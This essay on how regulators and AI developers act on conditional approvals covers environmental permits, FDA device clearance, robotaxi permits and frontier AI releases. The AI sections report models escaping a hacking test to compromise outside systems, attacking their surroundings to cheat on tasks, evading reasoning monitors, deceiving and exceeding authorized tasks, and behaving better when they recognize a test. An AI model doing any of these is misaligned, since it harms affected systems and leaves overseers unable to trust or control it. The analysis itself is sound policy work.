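A mining company can't restore a cleared forest as quickly as a drug company can withdraw a failed drug. In Australia, the federal environment minister decides whether projects that threaten protected species or places may go ahead, and usually attaches conditions. By June 2019, developers had referred 6,253 proposals to the minister, who had refused only 21, according to the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO), though some of the proposals turned out not to need approval.

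In 2007, the audit office found that the environment department lacked the information to tell whether developers were generally meeting these conditions, according to a later ANAO audit. The department set up a compliance branch that year. But by 2014 its staff had more approvals than they could monitor and had adopted a "generally passive approach" to most conditions, according to the audit as quoted in EcoNews' *Environment Department has ‘serious deficiencies’*. They had little idea how far many projects had progressed, even during land clearing, when the risk to wildlife is greatest.

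The conditions were often badly written. ANAO's 2020 audit, *Referrals, Assessments and Approvals of Controlled Actions*, found that 79% of the approvals it sampled had conditions that contained errors or did not follow the department's guidance. Some of these faults made the conditions harder to monitor.

Between June 2023 and March 2024, government officials checked 342 approvals for compliance with offset conditions, which require a developer to protect or restore habitat elsewhere in return for what it destroys. About one in seven was in breach, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. That is fewer than one might expect after fifteen years of weak monitoring. But a developer can satisfy a condition by buying suitable land and filing the required plan, even if no animals move there.

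In the United States, a federal agency must write a full environmental impact statement, which often takes years, for any project likely to have significant effects. It can skip the statement if it finds that promised mitigation measures will keep the effects from being significant. Lawyers call this a mitigated finding of no significant impact. If the developer then fails to carry out the measures, the project has the effects that should have triggered the full study, and it may already be built by then. In 2011, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality warned agencies not to rely on measures unless they could expect someone to have the authority and money to carry them out.

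The Army Corps of Engineers lets developers fill in a wetland on the condition that they create or restore another. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the files of 152 such permits. The Corps had required monitoring reports for 89 of them, but only 21 of those files showed that it had received one. Only 15% of the 152 files showed that the Corps had inspected the site. A missing report doesn't prove that a developer failed to do the work, but without a report or an inspection, the Corps couldn't tell.

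### Medical devices cleared by likeness to earlier ones

Drug companies need a new approval for each new drug, but makers of medical devices can often rely on the approval of an older product, sometimes another company's. Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer chooses a predicate, an earlier device already legally on sale, and shows that its own device is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ as long as the difference raises no new kinds of safety question and the new device is as safe and effective as the old one.

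*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines the new device's risk class and any special requirements for that type of product. Once cleared, the new device can serve as a predicate for the next, so small differences can add up. Suppose that reviewers accept a scanner program that finds 93% of tumors as equivalent to one that finds 95%. If they accept four more drops of two percentage points, the fifth descendant finds only 85%, although no single comparison looked unreasonable.

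Nearly all medical AI devices enter the American market through the FDA's 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an existing one, called a predicate. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 2023, 97% of which took this route. The 155 that took it in 2024 relied on 141 different main predicates, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifty of those predicates, about a third, did not use AI. All but four of the 141 had themselves reached the market through 510(k), so most of the new AI devices were judged against products that the FDA had judged against still older ones.

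Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced such chains further back in a 2023 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*. They found that more than a third of the AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 descended from devices without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one generation to the next. Few product recalls seemed to involve the AI component. This is mildly reassuring, but a program that misses tumors is less likely to prompt a recall than a machine with an obvious physical fault.

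Manufacturers may have tested a device's AI even if its predicate had none. The FDA can ask for performance data when the technology is new, and manufacturers often test imaging software on stored scans with known diagnoses. But outsiders can rarely judge how good the tests were. Only 53% of the public records for the 691 devices described a study. Six described a randomized trial, and 31 gave some demographic details about the patients. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of AI software for heart scans, concludes that clearance certifies equivalence to a predicate, not clinical benefit.

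The practical argument for clearance by likeness is that software improves quickly, and if every new version needed a full clinical trial, hospitals would be left using old versions with known faults. This argument is strongest for a new version of the same program doing the same job, and much weaker for a program that performs a different task from the device its predicate was compared with. The FDA can also approve specified changes to a device in advance.

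Some companies go further than their clearance allows. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 devices with their clearance summaries. About 81% matched. Another 13%, or 15 devices, were sold as AI products although their clearance did not cover AI, and the rest were debatable. The companies selling these 15 came close to treating a verdict as a license, because they promoted a cleared product for a feature that the FDA had not cleared. In most of the other cases, the law itself had extended the old verdict to the new device.

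### Two robotaxi permits on one day

Two robotaxi companies in San Francisco, Cruise and Waymo, received nearly the same permission on the same day, which allows a rare comparison. General Motors owned Cruise, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether driverless cars were safe enough for public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided whether a company could use them to carry passengers.

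On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023), both companies could already offer such rides for free. The vote let them earn money from every car they added, but it did not open any new streets to driverless cars.

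CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's request, records San Francisco's objections. Between late May and the end of December 2022, callers to the emergency line reported 92 cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly in traffic, most of them Cruise's. Cruise cars had also blocked buses and trams, and one had run over a fire hose. The city asked for something close to a staged limit. It wanted the cars kept out of downtown and off the roads at rush hour, and fleets expanded only in specified steps. It also asked for new measures of readiness and 30 days for the public to examine the results before any expansion.

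The commission refused them all. It said it was "concerned about potential risks, known and unknown" as the number of cars grew, but set no limit on hours, area or fleet size. Its 2020 rules did not make approval depend on past performance, and it considered the cars' driving ability the DMV's responsibility. It told Cruise that it expected the company "to be thoughtful". When SFMTA, the city's transport agency, asked for a rehearing of Waymo's permit, it complained that the commission knew of more than 50 incidents in which driverless cars had impeded emergency crews and had still imposed no requirement to avoid such incidents.

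The commission also rejected the city's analysis of Cruise's crashes, partly because it covered only about 790,000 miles of driving. That criticism was fair, since so few miles could not show whether Cruise was safer or more dangerous than human drivers. But the commission credited Cruise with "a good safety record" of five collisions without injury under its existing permit. An appendix to the same resolution describes a crash in June 2022 after which people in a driverless Cruise car and another vehicle were treated for minor injuries.

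When the city called for an environmental review, the commission replied that it first needed the data that expansion would generate. This is the best general argument for conditional approval, since some facts about a technology emerge only in use. But it does not explain why the expansion had to be unlimited, since a hundred additional cars would also have generated data.

Within days, the other agency, the DMV, asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a Cruise car with a passenger inside collided with a fire engine on August 17. The company agreed to run at most 50 cars by day and 150 at night.

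On the night of October 2, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise employees met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video they showed ended when the car first stopped, and the department learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise insisted that it had played the whole video. A law firm hired by the company later found that employees had tried to play the full video at several meetings with regulators but had internet problems, and that they did not mention the dragging aloud. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented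 safety information. That automatically suspended the citywide passenger permit as well, after 75 days, under the commission's rules.

In 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the collision. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Nothing in this record shows that Cruise read its permit as allowing more than its terms did. The permit did not limit fleet size, so Cruise could not have violated it by adding cars. The remaining conditions required Cruise to keep its cars safe and report honestly when they were not, and the regulators depended on Cruise to tell them about a failure. Once the DMV had the facts, suspending the permit stopped Cruise quickly, because the company could not legally operate without it.

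### Waymo's growth under the same terms

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) gave Waymo the same permission as Cruise to operate throughout San Francisco at any hour, and Waymo used it to grow far larger than Cruise ever was. Waymo opened its service there to everyone in June 2024. By its own count, it provided about 50,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in May 2024 and more than 400,000 in February 2026.

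Waymo had to apply again before it could charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles. Under the commission's rules, a robotaxi company must submit a revised safety plan and get a new approval to change the area, hours, types of road, speed or weather in which it operates. Fleet size is not on that list, so a company can add a thousand cars on streets where it already operates without a new approval.

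So far, Waymo's safety record supports those who wanted to let the industry expand. The company reports that over 127 million driverless miles through September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Waymo chose the method of comparison, but the mileage is large enough for a meaningful result. Serious crashes are so rare that human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 790,000 miles, the distance in the dispute over Cruise. A few dozen cars would have taken too long to drive enough miles for this comparison.

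Growth also exposed faults that the 2023 hearings had not covered. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars after some of them had illegally passed stopped school buses. On December 20 a power failure darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. A fleet of twenty cars would have sent only a few requests and waited briefly for answers, but Waymo's much larger fleet sent more than the workers could handle. Cars stopped in intersections and blocked traffic until the company suspended its service.

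## How frontier AI developers and governments act on conditional verdicts

California could stop Cruise because the company needed a permit to put driverless cars on the road. In the United States, developers of the most capable AI models need no permit to release them, and the company deploying a model usually issues the most important verdict itself. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each decided that a model was too good at hacking to release without special conditions. Within about two months, each had a model of that kind on general release. OpenAI also shelved a model that failed its tests.

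### What OpenAI's rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rulebook for severe risks, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. If a model reaches Critical, the safeguards must also cover its development, even if the company does not plan to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

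A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish when given only a goal.

The rules describe the danger much more precisely than the safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, defines three tiers of hacking ability, with examples of each. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But its rule for accepting a risk sets no maximum probability for such an incident and requires only "appropriate" safeguards. In the eight-term form of a verdict, r therefore has a severity but no probability, and n is missing.

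One defense of this vagueness is that nobody can yet calculate the probability of such an incident with much confidence, and a fixed list of safeguards would soon be out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, written largely in 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. But a loosely worded condition is also easy to relax. Critics disliked a sentence in the framework's 2025 version, quoted in Fortune (2025), which said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a release might make OpenAI's restraint less useful, but it wouldn't make OpenAI's own model any safer.

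### How OpenAI held Astra back for four weeks

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal hacking test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release, was not involved, but OpenAI still paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

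On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. It also said it would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI treated being unable to rule out the danger as enough reason to act.

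On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first model to do so, and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". The company released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The evidence for the first half of the verdict is strong. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The second half is harder to judge from outside. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but determined attackers try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, Astra would have about a 41% chance of refusing all of them. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has safeguards beyond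 the model's own refusals, including programs that screen conversations and a team that responds to new problems. The verdict therefore depends on how well the refusals and other safeguards work together, which the refusal rate alone does not measure.

OpenAI also needed evidence that Astra would not do harm unprompted. It based a test on the Hugging Face incident, giving models extremely hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

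But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. When testers told it to escape detection, it sometimes did. OpenAI says that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra breaks fewer rules overall. That answer is fair but incomplete, because monitoring is one of the mitigations the verdict relies on, and OpenAI was adding more monitoring just as it became less reliable.

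Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI qualified its own evidence. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, records that on September 9 the company explained which alignment tests it had built after training and how the cheating test related to training. The company also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caveat was correct, but anyone who decided to adopt Astra before that date did so without it.

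### Who could use Astra, from September to December

The general version of Astra can review code for security flaws and write patches, but OpenAI said this version would refuse more advanced requests, such as writing a demonstration attack, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A small group of testers got Astra's full abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to approved security workers through its Daybreak program. OpenAI says the program has a Blue level, which offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and a Red level, which offers models trained specially for security research.

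This restriction is a condition on the verdict that users can notice. Before anyone outside the company had used the model, the company also warned that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, and it expected them to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend". The staggered rollout frustrated users, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and promised broader access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

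| Date in 2026 | Wider access or use | New safeguard or check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 3 | General release of Astra, without advanced hacking help | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools |
| September 29 | "Dots", always-on agents that run on Astra | An added appendix to Astra's system card |
| November 5 | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized security model | – |
| November 9 | – | Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads |
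| November 16 | – | Outside assessors start working inside OpenAI |
| December 2 | Dots open to subscribers paying $20 a month | – |

OpenAI lists the November products in its *Safety* newsroom. GPT-6 Cyber's predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, was available through Daybreak Red. If OpenAI has kept that arrangement, it still applies the same limit on who may use such models, even though the models have become more powerful.

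The change in Dots matters more for scale. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts its user connects, without waiting for instructions. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots for its more expensive plans in September and opened them to $20 subscribers in December. The system card's change log describes Dots as "built on existing model and agent capabilities". That may well be true, but both the use and the volume changed. An agent that works all day in someone's email and bank accounts has far more opportunities to make a mistake than a model that answers when asked. To its credit, OpenAI amended the system card instead of silently applying the old verdict to the new product. Moving from expensive plans to cheaper ones would count as a staged limit only if OpenAI had first stated what results it needed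 to see from early users.

There is less evidence that OpenAI relaxed the safeguards themselves. It said it would keep "calibrating" them to reduce interruptions, but none of the six entries in the system card's change log up to September 29 records a change to the hacking safeguards. If the company later reduced interruptions, it could have used a better screening program, which stops fewer legitimate tasks and still catches the harmful ones, or a looser one, which lets more of both through. Users would notice the same improvement either way. When British police chiefs lowered their face-matching threshold again in 2024, the forces could see the leads they had been losing but not the false matches they had avoided, and OpenAI's customers are in a similar position. Telling a better program from a looser one would require the rates of false stops and missed misuse before and after the change.

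The outside assessors may eventually be able to measure this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that are to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has procedures for handling disputes and publishing results. It began two and a half months after Astra's release, too late to influence that verdict, though the assessors can still correct it.

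### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it in late September because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

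OpenAI made this decision without being forced to by a court or regulator, despite having a target release date and facing competition. It is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer stopping a release because of its own finding. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers yet, and people who wanted OpenAI's best model could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Withdrawing GPT-6 Astra for the same fault would have cost the company far more.

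The stop applied to one version. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and by November 17 the testing firm Artificial Analysis had ranked it second among all models (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, 2026). Customers waited a few weeks longer than planned for an upgrade. If OpenAI fixed the fault, the prior condition worked as it should, and the company could show that it did fix the fault by publishing both versions' results on the same alignment tests.

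OpenAI has also proposed applying such conditions earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that teaches models by rewarding success. The company says it is working toward full safety cases. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

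### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in April 2026, when it restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

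On June 9, nine weeks after Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards send some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Hacking was the reason for the April restriction, and on that risk the case for the June release rested on the new safeguards. Anthropic had not found the danger smaller than it thought, and it called Mythos 5, Fable's restricted twin, the most capable model it had ever trained. On other risks, its new findings before the release supported releasing a model of this class. It judged the risk from misaligned behavior still low, though it said that general availability had created new pathways to harm. It also found that the model remained well below its own engineers at AI research, and outside testing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,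 was consistent with that.

The April verdict was therefore roughly "acceptable for these users", and the June verdict was "acceptable for everyone, provided the safeguards catch dangerous requests". The June verdict depends heavily on how often those safeguards fail. In the later 5.1 versions, Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, and only a set of programs that screen requests separates the public product from the restricted one.

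It is hard to tell from Anthropic's regular risk reports how the company acts on conditional verdicts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds it odd that the report leaves hacking out of its main threat models. He also notes that Anthropic had reworded its risk thresholds, and that a trust with the power to request an outside review of the report had not requested one. He expects developers to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as though it had crossed one. He counts the second practice in their favor, and thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic have made good release decisions so far. But outsiders can't rely much on a condition that the developer can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

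### Three outside reviews of Anthropic's findings

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports in detail, with access to unpublished material. METR's conclusions all sound similar, but the support for them has changed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of taking harmful actions on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave three reasons: the models were unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, they could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and they probably had no stable dangerous goals. METR agreed that the risk was low but had reservations about the second and third reasons. It thought a model might reason in a misaligned way without writing it down.

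METR also agreed that the finding would hold for other models within the report's stated scope. The first reason kept this from becoming an open-ended permission, because the argument no longer applies to a model that works reliably for hours. Anthropic wrote a new report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Anthropic corrected its report in response to an earlier draft of the 2025 review. That draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because of these corrections.

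In March 2026 METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis. It worried that the model might have recognized when it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Some minor misbehavior had also escaped Anthropic's alignment tests, which suggested there might be more. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

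The May review covered a different claim by Anthropic, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because few people had answered it and its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the original evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own later tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

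The May review found, in effect, that Anthropic was probably right but had not shown it, even though its last line, like those of the other two reviews, reads as an endorsement.

### When deployment supplies the evidence

Using a model's public record to judge whether it is safe to deploy is somewhat circular, because the company had to deploy the model to create that record. If the model had been dangerous, the public would have discovered the danger before the reviewer did.

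Evidence from deployment is still useful. Real users ask for things that no tester thinks of, and a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test is less likely to do so in ordinary use. Deployment also produces far more conversations than testing does. If N conversations pass without a serious incident, the incident rate is probably below 3/N, at the usual 95% confidence level. A hundred million uneventful conversations would therefore suggest a rate below 3 in 100 million, and no laboratory could afford to run enough tests to show that.

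That calculation assumes somebody would notice every incident. If people would notice only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3/(N × d). With one incident in a hundred noticed, it rises to 3 in a million. If nobody would notice any, even a long record sets no limit.

The fraction probably differs a great deal between METR's two 2026 reviews. If a widely available model could automate a whole field of research, many people would have a reason to say so, so the lack of reports is informative. The sabotage Anthropic worries about includes corrupting the data used to train later models, and the effects of that corruption might not appear for years. A few weeks without reports are weak evidence against this kind of sabotage, but better evidence against a model that misbehaves openly and often.

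Developers can also miss problems in their own systems. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when the trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Evidence from use is most valuable for deciding what to do next. A company can reasonably argue that six months without incident justify keeping a model on the market or expanding its deployment. Those months can't justify the original release, because the company didn't have that evidence at the time. Applying the evidence to a new model requires a further inference. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview lists usage patterns and experience with earlier models among its background evidence. That experience counts for less when the jump between models is bigger,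 and Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as equal to several ordinary releases.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a new model to help build a better one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposes that the developer must first have the model in public use for at least 90 days. This would make evidence from deployment a condition for a step that may be riskier than ordinary use. It would also push companies to release models they might otherwise have kept back for good reasons. Anthropic's August report describes a model, known only as Model 2, that the company means to use only internally. Mowshowitz suggests it could be too specialized to sell or too dangerous to release.

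### How European rules let a finding carry over

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a recognized way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who follow it assess each of their most advanced models for severe risks, but they can do less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

A new model qualifies for a given risk only if the developer expects no materially different way for it to cause harm. It must score no more than negligibly higher than the old model on relevant tests. There must also be no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. The code usually requires testing by independent outside evaluators, but a model that qualifies does not need it for that risk.

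This resembles the clearance of medical devices by likeness to earlier ones, but the European rule is stricter. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or been on sale before the code appeared, so a developer cannot easily build a long chain of models that were each compared only with the last. The rule makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that has already passed, but it is weaker on scale. A cheaper model with the same test scores may reach ten times as many people, and the developer must judge whether that makes the risk materially different.

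The code also affects how developers write their verdicts. OpenAI's governance framework, which also serves as its public summary for the code, says the company records why it considers a model's risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning "may no longer hold". This record is close to a written scope for the verdict. If OpenAI published it for each model, outsiders could check whether a product like Dots was still within that scope.

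### Whether the American review has become a license

Conner calls the 30-day review under Executive Order 14409 a de facto licensing system. This is a claim about how the review works in practice, because the order disclaims any power to require licenses.

That claim should be taken seriously because a developer would find it hard to contest a result when the test is classified, the framework is unpublished, and one official both helps set the standard and applies it. Companies may also hesitate to refuse officials, even those with no legal power over them.

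The review is voluntary if a developer can release a model over the government's objection once the 30 days pass, without suffering for it. If developers always wait for approval, or lose contracts when they don't, the review works as a license despite the disclaimer. Astra's release doesn't show which is the case. OpenAI promised on August 7 to work with government agencies on testing and released the model 27 days later, which would fit a review of up to 30 days. But the company attributed the delay to its own framework, and it needed the time for its safeguards anyway.

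Secrecy is a problem even if the system is entirely voluntary. A developer could truthfully say that the government had tested its model, and a customer might take that as approval, even though nobody outside could tell which version the government had tested, for what, or with what result. OpenAI has since called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. Published criteria would make those institutions' findings harder to misuse.

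The review is also tied to the moment when outside partners receive a model, so it might miss a model that never leaves the company, like Anthropic's Model 2. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. OpenAI's rule for Critical models already does this, and its pause in August applied to work that no customer would have seen.

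### Applying the four tests to developers

| Decision | Did the company cite a verdict as a reason to expand? | Did use exceed its scope? | Were conditions unmet? | Would it have happened anyway? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Astra's release | Yes | No | Not shown | Yes, and probably sooner |
| Dots on Astra | In part, through the system card | Unclear, since the verdict set no limit on users | Not shown | Probably |
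| GPT-6.1 Astra | No | No release | Yes, so OpenAI shelved it | – |
| Fable 5 | Yes, a new one | No | Not shown | Probably |

None of these decisions meets the definition of reading a verdict as a license. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed or restricted models at some disadvantage to themselves, and both made new findings before widening access.

The tests are less informative here than for the police or the robotaxi companies because a company that issues its own verdicts can usually widen one instead of exceeding it. The hospital group wanted two hundred clinics but had an evaluator's report for only one, whereas OpenAI could widen its own verdict by adding an appendix. The same problem arose with Elevidys, where the regulator itself widened the approval, but here the developer also earns the revenue. A more useful test is whether new evidence supported each wider verdict, and how good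 that evidence was. There is a good deal of new evidence for Astra's general release, including some that counts against the company, but the public evidence on opening Dots to cheaper plans is too limited to decide.

The published record is also too thin to show what the verdicts contributed. OpenAI was always going to release a model like Astra, and the findings changed the timing of the release and what the model would refuse to do. Whether they changed anything else depends on what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and how the leadership replied. If the group had asked for a longer delay or a smaller first release and the leadership had refused, the published verdict could read the same.

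## Choosing between refusal, delay and conditional acceptance

An issuer usually can't control what a deployer does with a verdict, but it does choose the verdict's form. When the hospital group brought its chatbot to the evaluator, the evaluator had five options:

1. Refuse. This suits a system that is too dangerous and that no known mitigation would make acceptable. It also leaves the deployer with no approval to quote.
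2. Wait for more evidence. The issuer says what is missing and gives no verdict until it arrives. This works when the deployer can get the evidence without deploying, for example by running more test conversations.
3. Accept once the deployer has met prior conditions. This suits a system with a known fault and a known remedy, because the deployer can't start until the remedy works.
4. Accept with later conditions. Users get the benefits at once, and the deployer answers the remaining questions while the system runs.
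5. Accept a limited trial. This suits questions that only real use can answer, as long as the trial is small enough for its possible harm to be tolerable.

Conditions that can be met after deployment begins are tempting because the deployer can start immediately and the issuer can still say that it asked for safeguards. But once the system is running, the issuer may find it hard to say no, and people may be using the system without a safeguard they need.

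### The reactor near Detroit

The classic statement of the first problem comes from a dispute about nuclear power. In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. It was a fast breeder, a new type designed to produce more fuel than it consumed. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued a provisional construction permit that August, although its own safety advisers had not endorsed the design. The company could build the reactor but not run it until a final report gave reasonable assurance that operating it would not endanger the public.

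Three labor unions challenged the permit, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). The majority held that the commission could allow construction on a tentative finding that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could probably run safely at that site. The commission could leave the definitive finding until the company applied for an operating license. The majority reasoned that reactor technology was changing quickly and that engineers might solve some of the problems during construction.

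The unions feared the commission would be unable to ignore an enormous investment in its later decision. The company and the government both conceded that the commission had no authority to consider the investment, and the majority added that the company was building "at its own risk". Even with a license, the company would have to raise the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each step.

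Justice William Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. After a company has invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant.'" Senator Hubert Humphrey had given Congress the same warning in 1954. Industry witnesses had instead complained that a company might spend heavily on a reactor and then be unable to run it. Both sides expected the money to matter, but they disagreed about whether the agency or the company would give way.

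Douglas argues that investment raises the cost of reversing course, and that this cost influences the issuer and so weakens its power to refuse.

### What became of the reactor

By early 1958 the estimated cost had doubled to $70 million. The commission licensed the reactor, named Fermi 1, for low power in 1963 and for high power in December 1965. *Fermi*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor licensing in 1975, describes an accident in October 1966. As operators were raising the power, a metal plate came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and two fuel assemblies started to melt. The operators shut the reactor down, and no abnormal amount of radiation escaped.

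The builders had added the plate as a safety measure in 1959, late in the design. The majority had hoped that engineers would solve problems during construction, but this solution caused the accident. Raising the power in steps may have helped, because the fuel melted while the reactor was running well below full power.

It is harder to tell whether the investment swayed the commission. The commission licensed the reactor, as Douglas had predicted, but it had approved construction before the company poured any concrete, so it may have needed no persuading. In 1971 it helped keep the project going by no longer charging for fuel. In August 1972 it refused to extend the plant's license, even though the plant had cost more than $130 million. The company gave up that November because it could not fully fund a new core, according to the Power Reactor Development Company's *Retirement of the Enrico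 Fermi Atomic Power Plant, Supplement 1* (1975).

Later reactor cases suggest that investment can also help a regulator. In January 1984, an NRC licensing board refused to license Byron, a two-reactor plant in Illinois, because of deficiencies in quality assurance. That October, after taking more evidence, the board found that the company had corrected them, and it authorized the licenses. NRC appeal judges upheld the decision, and the NRC issued a full operating license in February 1985. The refusal became a delay, but the company had to fix the faults before the plant could start.

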